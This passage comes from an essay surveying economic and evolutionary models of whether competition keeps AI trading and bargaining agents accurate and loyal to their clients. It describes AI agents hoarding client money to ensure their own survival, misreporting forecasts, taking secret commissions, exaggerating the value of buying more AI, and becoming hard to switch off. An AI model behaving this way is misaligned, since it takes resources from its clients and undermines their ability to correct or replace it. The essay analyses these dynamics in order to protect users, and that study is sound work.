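per year. With an error of 0.1 and a risk aversion of 2, this is 0.25% a year, and the ratio takes about 277 years to halve. Even then, the inaccurate trader has about a one in five chance of being ahead, if they started level. The rate rises with the square of the error, so a trader who expects growth of 3.5% instead of 2% would fall behind by half in about 11 years.

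These traders are forecasting the growth of a whole economy, and evidence about that accumulates slowly. Selection is much faster when agents make many independent bets. The misinformed investor's error is comparable in size, but it lowers wealth growth by 0.005 per round instead of per year. At one bet a minute, a Kelly investor's wealth would double relative to the misinformed investor's in a little over two hours. Competition could therefore quickly eliminate trading agents that misjudge short-term price movements, but agents with mistaken views about the next decade will probably become obsolete long before competition eliminates them.

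### Agents that learn

Most of the traders so far have fixed beliefs. Majumdar's result also covers errors that change over time. The inaccurate trader vanishes if the sum of their squared errors is infinite and survives if it is finite. A trader whose error after $t$ years is proportional to $1/t$ therefore survives, but one whose error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ vanishes, even though that error also approaches zero.

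*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to learning algorithms. In its model, agents compete in a complete market and try to maximise the growth rate of their wealth. The paper measures an agent's performance by its *regret*, which after $T$ rounds is the log wealth that the best fixed portfolio in hindsight would have earned at the same prices, minus the agent's own log wealth. The prices cancel when two agents are compared, so the logarithm of their wealth ratio equals the difference between their regrets, plus a constant for their starting wealth. An agent therefore survives if and only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a constant.

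Even an investor who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the best portfolio in hindsight also fits chance variation in the outcomes. With two states, this regret averages about one half, no matter how long the market runs.

A *Bayesian* learner starts with a list of candidate probabilities, gives each a weight, and shifts weight towards the candidates that predict well. Betting on the weighted average has the same result as dividing the starting money among separate funds, one for each candidate, and never moving money between them. So if a Bayesian gives equal weight to ten candidates and one of them is correct, it will have at least a tenth of what an investor who knew the truth from the start would have. Its regret stays within a constant of that investor's, and it survives.

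A *no-regret* learner makes no assumptions about how the world works. It adjusts its portfolio in response to results, using a method that guarantees its average regret per round tends to zero. Computer scientists usually count this as success. But the total regret can still grow, and the best guarantees for this problem grow with the logarithm of $T$. For example, one such method behaves like a Bayesian that considers every possible probability instead of a short list. With two states, its regret is about half the logarithm of $T$, so its wealth relative to a well-informed rival's shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. After a million rounds, it has shrunk by a factor of about a thousand. By then the two agents' wealth is growing at almost the same rate, but the learner never regains the share it lost.

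Exact Bayesians thus drive out no-regret learners, but only if the true probabilities are among the candidates they consider. Otherwise a Bayesian settles on the closest wrong candidate, its regret grows in proportion to $T$, and any no-regret learner eventually drives it out. In one simulation, state 1 had a 70% chance, and the Bayesian's nearest candidate was 80%. The Bayesian converged quickly and held at least half the wealth in about half of the first 10,000 rounds. But in the second half of a million-round run, the no-regret learner had almost all the wealth almost all the time.

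A Bayesian with a smaller error can survive longer. If its best candidate is off by one percentage point, it can survive for at most on the order of 10,000 rounds against an exact Bayesian and 100 million against a no-regret learner whose regret grows with the square root of $T$.

A Bayesian agent can also fail when the correct hypothesis is among those it considers. Easley and colleagues consider an agent that slightly overweights or underweights the latest observation at random, with errors that average zero. If the errors are 10% either way, one in each direction multiplies the accumulated evidence by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so old evidence gradually fades. The agent never settles on the truth, and its regret again grows in proportion to $T$. The theorem covers errors of any size but gives no rate, and an agent with very small errors might stay nearly right for longer than any market lasts.

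Changing conditions cause a related problem. A Bayesian agent that has seen 1,000 rounds under one set of probabilities may need about another 1,000 to abandon them after a change. Easley and colleagues propose two remedies. The agent can keep a small, slowly shrinking weight on every candidate so that it can revive a discarded one, or it can run a no-regret method in the background and switch to it if the Bayesian method falls too far behind.

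The possibilities real trading agents consider are unlikely to include the exact truth, so the results about flawed Bayesians probably describe them better. Competition would then favour agents that notice when their picture of the market is wrong. Easley and colleagues add that all this depends on compounding. A slow learner that earns a separate profit each round and doesn't reinvest it can stay in business indefinitely.

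### Exceptions

Several changes to the model let inaccurate traders survive. The traders above have a fixed coefficient of risk aversion, so a rich trader behaves like a scaled-up version of a poor one. Kogan, Ross and colleagues showed in 2009 that accurate beliefs prevail if total wealth is bounded or if risk aversion stays within limits as people grow richer or poorer, but not much more generally. A vanishing trader can also still influence prices, as earlier work by Kogan, Ross and colleagues showed with a pessimist who bets on disasters. Majumdar finds that if a vanishing trader keeps switching between optimism and pessimism, their influence on very long-dated bonds may never settle, even though their share of consumption goes to zero.

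The standard model also uses one number for two traits, dislike of gambling and reluctance to postpone consumption. *Recursive preferences*, which financial economists often use to explain asset prices, let the two vary separately. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2011) found that, with such preferences, an accurate trader and an inaccurate one can both survive for plausible values of the two traits. If both traders dislike risk, risky assets must offer high returns, and the optimist collects more of those returns by holding more of the assets. If both are also willing to wait, a trader who expects high returns from their own portfolio will save more. In the standard model, a stronger dislike of risk means less willingness to wait, so the two effects offset each other. Recursive preferences remove that link, and an optimist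 can then even take over the whole economy.

Incomplete markets may be the most important exception in practice, because real markets don't let traders bet on every outcome. In an example from Blume and Easley, the only asset doubles in value each round. One trader knows this, while another expects it to triple and therefore saves more. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to under 2% in ten rounds. The accurate trader would bet against tripling, but the market offers no such bet. In a more complicated version, the optimist vanishes when the missing bet is added. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices* cites numerical examples from Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2014) in which less informed agents survive and even dominate when markets are incomplete.

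Restrictions on what a trader may hold also affect survival. *Long-run survival in limited stock market participation models with power utilities* (Kwon and Larsen, 2025) models a trader who may hold only a safe asset while a rival can also hold stocks. The restricted trader does not survive if the two are equally patient, but both can survive if the restricted trader is sufficiently more patient. An AI agent whose cautious client forbids it to buy stocks is in a similar position.

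Luck matters more in large populations. Suppose 1,024 traders are each certain of a different sequence of ten coin tosses and bet everything on it. One of them will be right, and will end up 1,024 times richer than a sensible trader who started with the same amount and bet equally on heads and tails. In a model with a continuum of traders, the economist Filippo Massari found that lucky traders with wrong beliefs can win out over skilled ones, and that attitudes to risk again affect survival. But a real population eventually runs out of lucky traders. Even a billion could cover every possible sequence of only about 30 tosses.

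New traders may also keep arriving. In a 1990 model by De Long and colleagues, every generation includes the same proportion of mistaken traders, who influence prices indefinitely. *Heterogeneous Beliefs with Finite-Lived Agents* (Brown and Rogers, 2009) describes traders who learn rationally but die before they can become certain of the truth.

Even slow entry can overwhelm selection. Suppose inaccurate traders fall behind by 0.25% a year, as in the 277-year example, while newcomers acquire 2% of all wealth each year and half of them are inaccurate. Inaccurate traders will then permanently hold about 47% of the wealth. AI companies replace their models every few months, so the mix of beliefs among trading agents may depend more on what developers release than on which agents made money.

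### Agents that manage other people's money

In all these models, traders invest their own money and decide when to consume. An AI agent that manages a client's capital may not control its payouts. If a contract fixes them as a share of the fund, the agent can't survive as the bold investor did, by saving more when it sees a bargain. Appetite for risk then matters as it did in the previous section, and cautious optimists may prosper. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (2023) describes a market where they do. If traders there are more cautious than Kelly investors, wealth ends up with those who are too optimistic.

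If agents can vary their payouts, selection by wealth should push them towards accuracy and patience. Clients benefit from accuracy when the agent uses it on their behalf. But selection acts on the beliefs an agent trades on, not on what it tells its client, so an agent that forecasts returns well and misreports them to the client has the same survival index as an honest one.

The index also leaves out who does the consuming. In the equations, an agent's survival prospects are the same whether $c_i$ is a client's retirement income or a developer's spending on new data centres.

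Competition can favor an agent that is more patient than its client wants it to be. Suppose a client has a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 2. A loyal agent pays out on the schedule these preferences imply. Another, equally accurate agent manages an identical client's money as if the discount rate were 1%, and so pays out less in the early years. If funds like the second come to dominate the market, the loyal agent's fund shrinks relative to them by about 1% a year, four times as fast as it would from a belief error of 0.1.

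## Theory: whether competition keeps managers and delegates loyal to owners

An AI agent that holds back money its client wants to spend resembles a company manager who keeps cash instead of paying dividends. In Dutta and Radner's model (*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, 1999), a manager who pays investors as much as possible almost surely goes bankrupt eventually, while one who pays them less may survive for ever. This is nearly the opposite of Friedman's claim that competition leaves only profit-maximising firms, which implies that managers who keep cash should disappear.

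### Why the best-paying fund goes bankrupt

The model fits a trading account run by an AI agent as well as it fits a firm. Suppose the account earns $10,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $30,000. Earnings arrive continuously and at random, and past earnings don't help to predict future ones. If $y$ is the starting capital, $X(t)$ the total earned by time $t$ and $W(t)$ the total paid out, the account holds

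$$Y(t) = y + X(t) - W(t).$$

If the account's balance reaches zero, the account closes for good. The agent chooses when and how much to pay the owner, but can't ask for the money back. In the simplest version, extra capital doesn't raise earnings, so cash in the account is useful only for absorbing losses.

Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all payouts to the owner, discounted at the market rate of interest. They considered using earnings instead, but a manager who maximised discounted earnings would never pay the owner anything, because payouts add nothing to earnings and bring bankruptcy closer. A developer who rewards an AI agent for its account's earnings would give it the same incentive never to pay out.

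To maximise payouts, the agent should pay nothing while the account is below a threshold, $b^*$, and immediately pay out anything above it. Each extra dollar in the account makes bankruptcy less likely, but the benefit shrinks as the account grows. With interest at 5%, the formulas in Dutta and Radner's proof imply that a dollar added to a nearly empty account is worth about $3.80 to the owner. Once the account holds about $120,000, another dollar kept there is worth only $1, the same as if it were paid out.

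This rule eventually ruins the account because the balance can never rise above $120,000, and a long enough run of losses from there will wipe it out. If the risk were 2% a year, the account would have a 13% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 24,000 chance of lasting five centuries. In this example, an account that starts at the threshold lasts 48 years on average. Dutta and Radner proved that the expected lifetime is finite even if the manager can choose among investments, as long as all of them carry some risk and returns diminish as capital grows.

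An agent that pays a fixed amount $w$ each year, less than its average earnings $m$, tends to move away from zero over time. Its chance of never going bankrupt is

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{2(m-w)\,y}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ is the variance of annual earnings. For accounts that start with $120,000, the policies compare as follows.

| Payout policy | Chance of lasting for ever | Value of payouts to the owner |
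|---|---|---|
| Everything above $120,000 | 0% | $200,000 |
| $8,000 a year | 41% | $126,000 |
| $5,000 a year | 74% | $88,000 |
| Nothing | 93% | $0 |

The loyal agent, which maximises profit, also takes more risk. The hoarder, which cares only about survival, always picks the investment with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. The loyal agent does so only when the account is nearly empty. It accepts more variance as capital builds up, and at the threshold it picks the investment with the highest average earnings, however risky. Someone who judged these agents by how prudent they look would therefore prefer the hoarder. Some owners, such as a university whose endowment has to last for centuries, would want the hoarder too, but the owner in the table loses more than half the account's value if the agent pays only $5,000 a year.

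New firms don't change the long-run result. Suppose 100 accounts open each year under the threshold rule, along with 10 hoarders that pay out $5,000 a year. The number of threshold accounts levels off at about 4,800, because each lasts 48 years on average. But about seven of each year's ten hoarders never close, so their number keeps growing, and they outnumber the threshold accounts after about 650 years. The theorem is therefore a weak guide to the next few decades of competition between AI agents. Hoarding increases power much sooner. After a century, the surviving hoarders hold more than $600,000 each on average, five times what a threshold account can hold.

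### How hoarders raise money

Although investors would presumably rather fund the agent that pays them most, Dutta and Radner argue that a manager has to offer only the market return, which may be less than the most the manager could produce.

If a manager could generate payouts worth $1.50 for every dollar invested, and investors can get $1.20 elsewhere, the manager needs to give them only 80% of the maximum. Dutta and Radner describe a manager who works out what a profit-maximising firm would pay at each moment, gives investors 80% of that, and keeps the other 20% in the firm instead of taking it as pay. When the profit-maximising firm would have gone bankrupt, this firm still has a reserve. From then on it pays out little or nothing, and it has some chance of surviving for ever. Its investors have received the market return, so whether the manager was disloyal depends on whether the contract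 required that return or the manager's best efforts.

There is no such slack if the market return equals the best attainable return. This can happen if there are enough equally good managers to absorb all of investors' money. Only profit-maximisers then get funding, although they still go bankrupt one by one. Dutta and Radner thought this case unrealistic because firms differ in productivity. In their model with start-up costs, the slack disappears only if anyone can copy the best firm instantly and without limit, so even a short delay in copying would leave some slack.

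AI agents come closer to this than any firm that existed in 1999. A company can launch thousands of copies of its best agent within minutes, and clients then have little reason to put up with a worse one. But the company can't copy the opportunities the agent exploits. And if it is the only company with the model, it can offer clients just enough to keep them and take the rest for itself. Easy copying therefore helps clients mainly when several companies have equally good agents.

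### Payout, growth and clients who move their money

The accounts above earn the same amount whatever their size. When earnings are proportional to capital, as they were for the investors in earlier sections, payouts also slow growth. Suppose two equally skilled agents start with the same capital. One pays out 3% of its capital each period and the other pays out nothing. After 100 periods, the first has $0.97^{100}$, or about one twentieth, of the other's capital.

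Clients can reverse this by moving their money. If they transfer a fraction $x$ of the hoarder's capital to the paying agent each period, the ratio $r$ of the paying agent's capital to the hoarder's follows

$$r_{t+1} = \frac{0.97\,r_t + x}{1-x}.$$

A transfer of 1.5% keeps the two agents level. With 2%, the paying agent eventually has twice as much capital as the hoarder, and with 3% or more the hoarder's share falls to zero. So clients don't have to be very vigilant, but they must be able to withdraw their money. If the hoarder's contract prevents withdrawals, only new savings can help the paying agent, and keeping it level would take new savings each period worth 1.5% of all the capital the two agents manage.

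### Refinancing and takeovers

A loyal agent that goes bankrupt through bad luck is as skilled as it was before, so its owner could refill the account. In the example, $120,000 of new capital buys payouts worth $200,000, so refilling is worthwhile unless fees and other costs exceed about $80,000. Dutta and Radner accept that a firm can survive indefinitely this way, but point out that the owner will eventually give up if each rescue costs more than the last.

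For AI agents, this seems the best reply to their theorem, because topping up an account may take only a bank transfer. But the owner has to be able to tell whether losses come from bad luck or disloyalty. Dutta and Radner cite their earlier work on owners who can't see what managers do and therefore dismiss any manager whose losses become large enough. A profit-maximising manager is sure to lose that much eventually, while one who hoards a large reserve may never do so.

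Managers who hoard cash instead face the threat of a takeover, in which outsiders buy the company, replace the manager and pay the cash out. Oprea's *Free cash flow and takeover threats* describes Michael Jensen's 1986 theory that managers with more cash than good projects spend it on vanity projects, empire building or themselves, and that the threat of a takeover restrains them. Dutta and Radner expect this threat to limit hoarding without ending it, because takeovers are expensive and can destroy the existing management's know-how. The equivalent for an AI agent is a client who dismisses it and takes back the account. This is easy if the account is in the client's name, but much harder if the agent's company holds the money or a new agent would have to learn the client's affairs from scratch.

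People hoard even when they are managing their own money. In Oprea (2014), *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, subjects watched a cash balance rise and fall at random and set the level above which the computer would pay them the excess. They kept what was paid out but lost any cash left in the account at the end of a round. Subjects moved towards the most profitable level when it also gave a good chance of survival, but persistently kept too much cash in the account when profit and survival conflicted.

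Ordinary caution doesn't explain the hoarding. Oprea's online supplement shows that the typical subject's hoarding made earnings more variable as well as lower, and an extremely cautious subject should have withdrawn everything at the start. Oprea concludes that people are biased towards survival. An AI model that learns from human business decisions might pick up the same bias and hoard even before competition selects for hoarding.

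### When competition does favour profit-maximisers

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, found conditions under which Friedman's argument works. In their main model, each owner has one firm, which can't borrow or sell shares, so it can grow only from its own earnings. The firm follows a fixed rule for what to produce, but the owner decides how much money to take out. Earnings aren't random, so bad luck can't close a well-run firm. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return, the other firm's share of capital falls to zero.

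Patience can outweigh good management here, as it outweighed accuracy among investors. The outcome depends on the owner's discount factor multiplied by the firm's gross return. For an owner with a discount factor of 0.95 and a firm that returns 10%, the product is 1.045. For an owner with a discount factor of 0.97 and a firm that returns only 8%, it is 1.048, so this firm slowly drives out the one with the higher return.

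The most useful difference between the two models is who controls the payout. In Dutta and Radner's model, the manager can build up the firm by paying investors less. In Blume and Easley's, the owner sets the payout, so a manager can make the firm grow faster only by earning more, which the owner also wants. This suggests that people who hire an AI agent to invest their savings could protect themselves by letting it choose the investments but not the withdrawals. The agent could still take commissions, but it couldn't grow by holding on to the client's money.

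Even when managers are loyal and owners are equally patient, less efficient firms can win. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four firms turn the same input into two goods that people want to use together. Two firms specialize, one in each good, and together they could produce more of both goods than the other two firms, which each make a mixture. But when a specialist grows, it produces so much of its good that the price collapses, so its capital repeatedly grows and shrinks. The mixed producers have steadier revenue, and if consumers are unwilling enough to substitute one good for the other, they end up with all the capital. A newcomer with one of the specialists' superior technologies would then lose its money, even if it started with a third of the capital. If the two specialists merged, they could coordinate their output and drive the mixed producers out.

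Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, models a market that gives Friedman's argument more support. One new firm enters each period, picks an output at random and never changes it. A firm leaves when its accumulated profit falls below zero. If firms are small and entry is cheap, newcomers keep reducing margins until nearly all the survivors are firms that happened to pick their profit-maximising output and also have the best technology and the strongest demand. But Luo's firms add all their profits to their own wealth, so the model shows selection for making money and doesn't test whether firms pass it on to their owners. An AI agent that traded profitably but never paid its client would survive under the same rule.

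Blume and Easley also consider what happens when investors can choose among firms. Competition then selects among investors, and firms thrive or fail with their backers. If every investor forecasts correctly, badly run firms never get any money. Investors who forecast incorrectly can keep a badly run firm going without necessarily going broke. In one example, an investor always puts an eighth of their money into an inferior technology. A rival who expects the prices that would prevail if everyone were rational takes over the market only if they start with more than 99.9% of the wealth. Loyal AI agents could likewise lose out because the clients who recognise loyalty don't control enough of the money.

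### Harming rivals

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power may gain an advantage over its competitors by giving up some of its profit, if they lose more as a result. The firm becomes less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is $12 minus $1 for every unit the two firms sell in total. If each makes 4 units, the profit per unit is $4 and each firm earns $16. Neither could earn more by changing only its own output. If one firm makes 6 units instead, the profit per unit falls to $2, so that firm earns $12, which is $4 less than before, and its rival earns $8, which is $8 less.

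Overproducing can help an agent survive if survival depends on rank. For example, a supervisor program might compare two selling agents and replace the less profitable one with a copy of the other. This could push both agents to make 6 units each, which reduces the margin to zero. If one agent cut back to 4, it would earn $8 while its rival earned $12, so the supervisor would replace it. Both owners therefore earn nothing, though they could earn $16 each if both agents made 4 units. The problem is worst among a few large competitors, because an agent that is one of thousands can hardly affect the price.

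### Hiring an aggressive delegate

An aggressive agent can also make its owner richer, if rivals know about it in advance and back off. John Vickers's 1985 paper *Delegation and the theory of the firm* opens with the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that extortionists employ thugs or sadists because threats from such people are easier to believe. Vickers applies the idea to a monopolist that faces a possible competitor. In the market above, a firm on its own would make 6 units and earn $36. If a competitor entered, the monopolist would do better to share the market and earn $16 than to start a price war. The competitor knows this, so it enters. But if the monopolist's owner has hired a manager who is known to fight however much the firm loses, the competitor stays away and the owner keeps the $36.

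Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) studied owners who reward their managers partly for revenue. A simple version is a delegate who cares about the owner's profit plus a bonus of $e$ dollars for each unit sold. (The owner can lower the delegate's salary to make up for the bonus.) If the rival makes $q'$ units, this delegate makes

$$q = \frac{12 + e - q'}{2}.$$

A loyal delegate has $e = 0$. If the rival's delegate is loyal, the owner's best choice is a bonus of $3. The owner's delegate then makes 6 units, and the rival's cuts back to 3 because the market is nearly full. If each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's, both choose $2.40.

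| Delegates | Units made | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both loyal | 4 and 4 | $16 and $16 |
| One aggressive, one loyal | 6 and 3 | $18 and $9 |
| Both aggressive | 4.8 and 4.8 | $11.52 and $11.52 |

Each owner has a reason to hire an aggressive delegate, whatever the other does, but when both do, they earn less than if they had hired loyal ones. Customers benefit because total output rises and the price falls.

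The effect depends on how firms compete. Sklivas (1987) found that when firms choose prices instead of quantities, the incentives owners give their delegates make the market more like a cartel. Owners want delegates who are reluctant to cut prices, because rivals respond by keeping their own prices high. If AI agents mostly set prices, customers would therefore have more to fear from reluctant price-cutters than from aggressive ones.

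An owner who hires an aggressive delegate knowingly chooses the delegate's goal and collects the gains, so the delegate isn't disloyal in the sense used here. Suppose instead that the owner asked for a delegate that maximises profit, but the delegate makes 6 units because a supplier secretly pays it for each one. That delegate is disloyal, like DeMott's jockey, even if the rival knows about the payments and makes less in response, so that the owner earns the same $18. The sales records are the same in both cases, so telling the delegates apart requires knowing who set the goal and whether the owner agreed to it.

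The owner's plan also conflicts with what the owner will later want. Once the rival has committed to 3 units, the owner would earn more, $20.25, if the delegate made 4.5 units instead of 6. The owner will be tempted to call the delegate off, and a rival who expects this won't back down. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a delegate as a commitment device when its instructions are irreversible. To serve this purpose, the delegate has to ignore its owner just when the owner would gain from changing course. Most people who use AI agents will want to be able to stop or redirect them, and may have to give up some bargaining power to do so.

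### When rivals cannot see the delegate's goals

All this assumes the rival knows about the bonus. If it doesn't, it has to guess what the delegate will do, and a secret bonus can't change the guess. The owner then earns most with a loyal delegate, whatever the rival makes. The rival can work this out too, so both firms hire loyal delegates, and each makes 4 units and earns $16.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that this reasoning holds if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating a delegate, and if owner and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz argues that these conditions typically fail. For example, owners often can't see how hard their salespeople work, so they pay commissions. A rival can guess without reading the contract that the sales staff are on commission and will push for volume. The contract that the owner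 wrote to prevent laziness then also works as a commitment to compete aggressively.

Real firms may rarely use the strategy deliberately. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Bloomfield noted that the strategy works only if firms credibly disclose how they pay their managers, and that no empirical evidence had shown firms using it.

The same issue arises when nobody chooses the delegates and competition multiplies the ones that earn most. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) asked which preferences survive when people meet at random, act on their own preferences, and reproduce according to their actual payoffs. If nobody can see anyone else's preferences, a stable outcome must be one in which each player does as well as possible given what the other does. In the market above, that means 4 units each, so delegates behave as if they were loyal. A stable outcome must instead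 be efficient for the players if everyone's preferences are visible. The two sellers would then each make 3 units and earn $18, as they would in a cartel.

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel (2007) proved that in almost every game, and for almost any way of distorting a player's goals, some amount of distortion benefits the player because of how opponents react. Competition therefore won't eliminate distorted goals, and this can hold even when opponents see those goals imperfectly.

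The two results can be reconciled by considering how often opponents see the delegate's goals. Suppose a delegate with a bonus of size $e$ faces a loyal rival who discovers the bonus with probability $p$, and the delegate knows whether the rival has discovered it. The rival's reaction brings an expected gain roughly proportional to $p \times e$ when the bonus is small. Departing from the loyal output brings a loss proportional to $e^2$, which is much smaller than the gain when $e$ is small enough. So some bonus is worthwhile unless $p$ is zero.

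| Chance that the rival sees the bonus | Best bonus | Owner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $16.00 |
| 10% | $0.27 | $16.02 |
| 50% | $1.41 | $16.47 |
| 100% | $3.00 | $18.00 |

At 10%, the gain is about 0.1%, so competition would favour the distorted delegate only very slowly, and many other differences between agents would matter more. Dekel and colleagues similarly found that even a little visibility can destabilise an outcome that would be stable if preferences were completely hidden, provided the outcome is inefficient for the players, as it is here.

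### What counterparties can see of an AI agent

A vendor that bargains with an AI agent can usually read the agent's messages but not its system prompt. If the agent says it may not pay more than $300, the vendor learns little, because an agent with a limit of $450 could say the same thing. Tough instructions from the user won't make the vendor back down in advance if the vendor can't verify them, but they may still affect how the agent bargains. Researchers can test this in trials that vary the agents' instructions.

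A vendor can fairly easily learn the dispositions that most agents of one kind share, but one user's private instructions are mostly hidden from it. Developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and a vendor that knows which model it faces can run its own copies and see when they give in. A vendor that deals with thousands of agents from one company will also learn their habits. If competition does reward distorted goals, it will probably reward distortions in the model or the company's standing prompt, over which users have the least control.

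Making an agent's incentives visible can also hurt the user. If vendors know that a company earns a fee for every purchase its agents complete, they may expect those agents to be eager to close, and so hold out for a higher price. This is the opposite of Katz's sales commission, because the known incentive commits the agent to bargaining weakly.

Agents could become more transparent, for example if an outside auditor certified the instructions they run on. Users could then detect hidden commissions more easily. But if vendors and rival agents also saw the certificate, $p$ would rise towards one, and owners would have more to gain from agents with distorted goals. An auditor that reported only to the user would avoid this.

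## Arguments from evolution about AI systems

In the economic models in earlier sections, whether competition rewards loyalty depends on who controls payouts and what rivals can see. Hendrycks (2023) draws a much more general conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing from three premises that competition will tend to make the most influential AI agents selfish, even if many of their developers want the opposite.

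1. AI agents differ from each other, new agents resemble the ones they are based on, and some kinds spread faster than others.
2. Under those conditions, selection usually favours selfish traits.
3. Competition among companies and among countries will weaken deliberate human control over AI, so selection will largely determine which agents survive.

If all three hold, the agents with the most influence will tend to act against human interests.

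By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, such as its code or its habits, often at the expense of others. The behaviour doesn't have to be intentional. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, counts as selfish because it makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat them both. An AI system that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish too. But a bookkeeping agent that replaces a firm's accountants at the owner's request is selfish by this definition and still loyal to the owner. Even if Hendrycks's argument succeeds, some of the selfish agents it predicts could serve their own users well while harming other people.

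### Variation and inheritance

Hendrycks expects variety among AI agents because companies will adapt them to different tasks and give them different limits. One company might tell its agent not to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. New models can inherit traits without being exact copies, because developers modify existing models, imitate successful ones, and reuse data and designs even when they train a model from scratch.

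In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets these minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that it resembles biological evolution only loosely. Animals inherit small, mostly random changes from one or two parents, whereas AI developers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from competitors. They argue that natural selection weakens as more ideas pass between lineages.

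This weakens the analogy with animals but does little to protect users. If one shopping company finds that hidden commissions are profitable, its rivals can adopt the practice within weeks instead of waiting for it to arise by chance.

Hendrycks's claim that Darwinian logic applies outside biology relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes in any population. Let $z$ be 1 for a loyal agent and 0 for a disloyal one, and let $w$ be the number of copies an agent leaves. Then

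$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The covariance term measures selection, and is negative if disloyal agents leave more copies than loyal ones. The other term measures how copies differ from the original agents, for example because developers retrained them.

Suppose half of all agents are loyal. Each year a loyal agent leaves one copy and a disloyal agent leaves 1.1 on average. Selection alone would cut the loyal share from 50% to 47.6% in the first year. But if developers find 10% of the new disloyal copies each year and retrain them to be loyal, the share rises to 52.9% in the first year and approaches 100% over many years. If they retrain only 5%, the share settles at 55%.

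Hendrycks in effect expects the covariance to be negative and the correction to be too weak. The equation holds for any population, so it can't show whether either expectation is correct.

### Who does the choosing

Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect selfish agents to spread. An agent that will break the law when it can get away with it has more options than one that never will. An agent that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is. Companies are also less likely to switch off an agent that their daily operations depend on. Animals sometimes help each other, mainly when they are related or can expect help in return, but Hendrycks doubts that such mechanisms would protect people from AI systems that no longer needed them.

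The argument about extra options is weaker if other people can see which rules an agent follows. The monopolist in the previous section gained by hiring a manager who was known to be unable to back down. Similarly, an agent that provably couldn't accept commissions might win customers from one that only promised not to.

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that people choose which AI systems get copied. Dog breeders have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and have killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people. This process meets every condition for natural selection, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it makes little theoretical difference in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve. They call a population *domesticated*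 if people control its reproduction and *feral* if it has escaped that control. Companies decide which models to develop and release, so today's models are domesticated.

This is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish AI. It is less reassuring about loyalty to users, because breeders select for what they want, and the user of an AI agent usually isn't the breeder. The company behind agent B, the shopping agent that paid $350 for a $300 phonograph, may test several versions and keep the one that earns the most. That is domesticated evolution, and it produces an agent loyal to the company.

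Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and could breed military AI. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* compares AI selected to hold people's attention with cigarettes designed by tobacco companies to be addictive, and attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. This distinction matters for predicting whether AI systems will seek power for themselves, but it doesn't change the loss to a user who overpays by $50.

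### Whether competition makes technology safer

Hendrycks argues that competition has already eroded safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Today's neural networks are more capable, but their makers understand them much less.

Boudry and Friederich answer with the examples of aviation and nuclear power, which both grew safer under commercial competition. Airlines that neglect safety can lose their reputation and customers. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am and led to costly settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor, because it has far more uses and its workings are harder to understand. But they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness, and they point out that breeders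 bred plants and animals successfully for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

The comparison with airlines works only for failures that customers hear about, as they do with plane crashes. Competition should therefore do more to stop agents from emptying bank accounts than to stop them from quietly steering customers' purchases.

Firms that want efficient machines may still spread machines that favour other machines over efficiency if AI influences decisions about AI. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models profit-maximising firms that use AI in production, including the production and promotion of AI itself. Machines programmed to tilt production in favour of machines can displace those aligned with efficient production. Ely and Szentes find that transparency is crucial to whether market forces prevent this. For example, a purchasing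 agent might slightly exaggerate the benefits of buying more AI agents. Firms that couldn't detect the exaggeration would buy more copies of the agent than they needed, which would spread the tendency to exaggerate.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher revived the debate in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

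AI researchers already commonly breed prompts and models by generating many versions, testing them and building on the best. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) applies selection to prompts in an artificial market. Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, is closer to an ecosystem. Parasites and other cheats evolved there, although no one had selected for them.

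Müller and colleagues believe that AI research is gradually moving towards ecosystems. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Boudry disagrees because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring.

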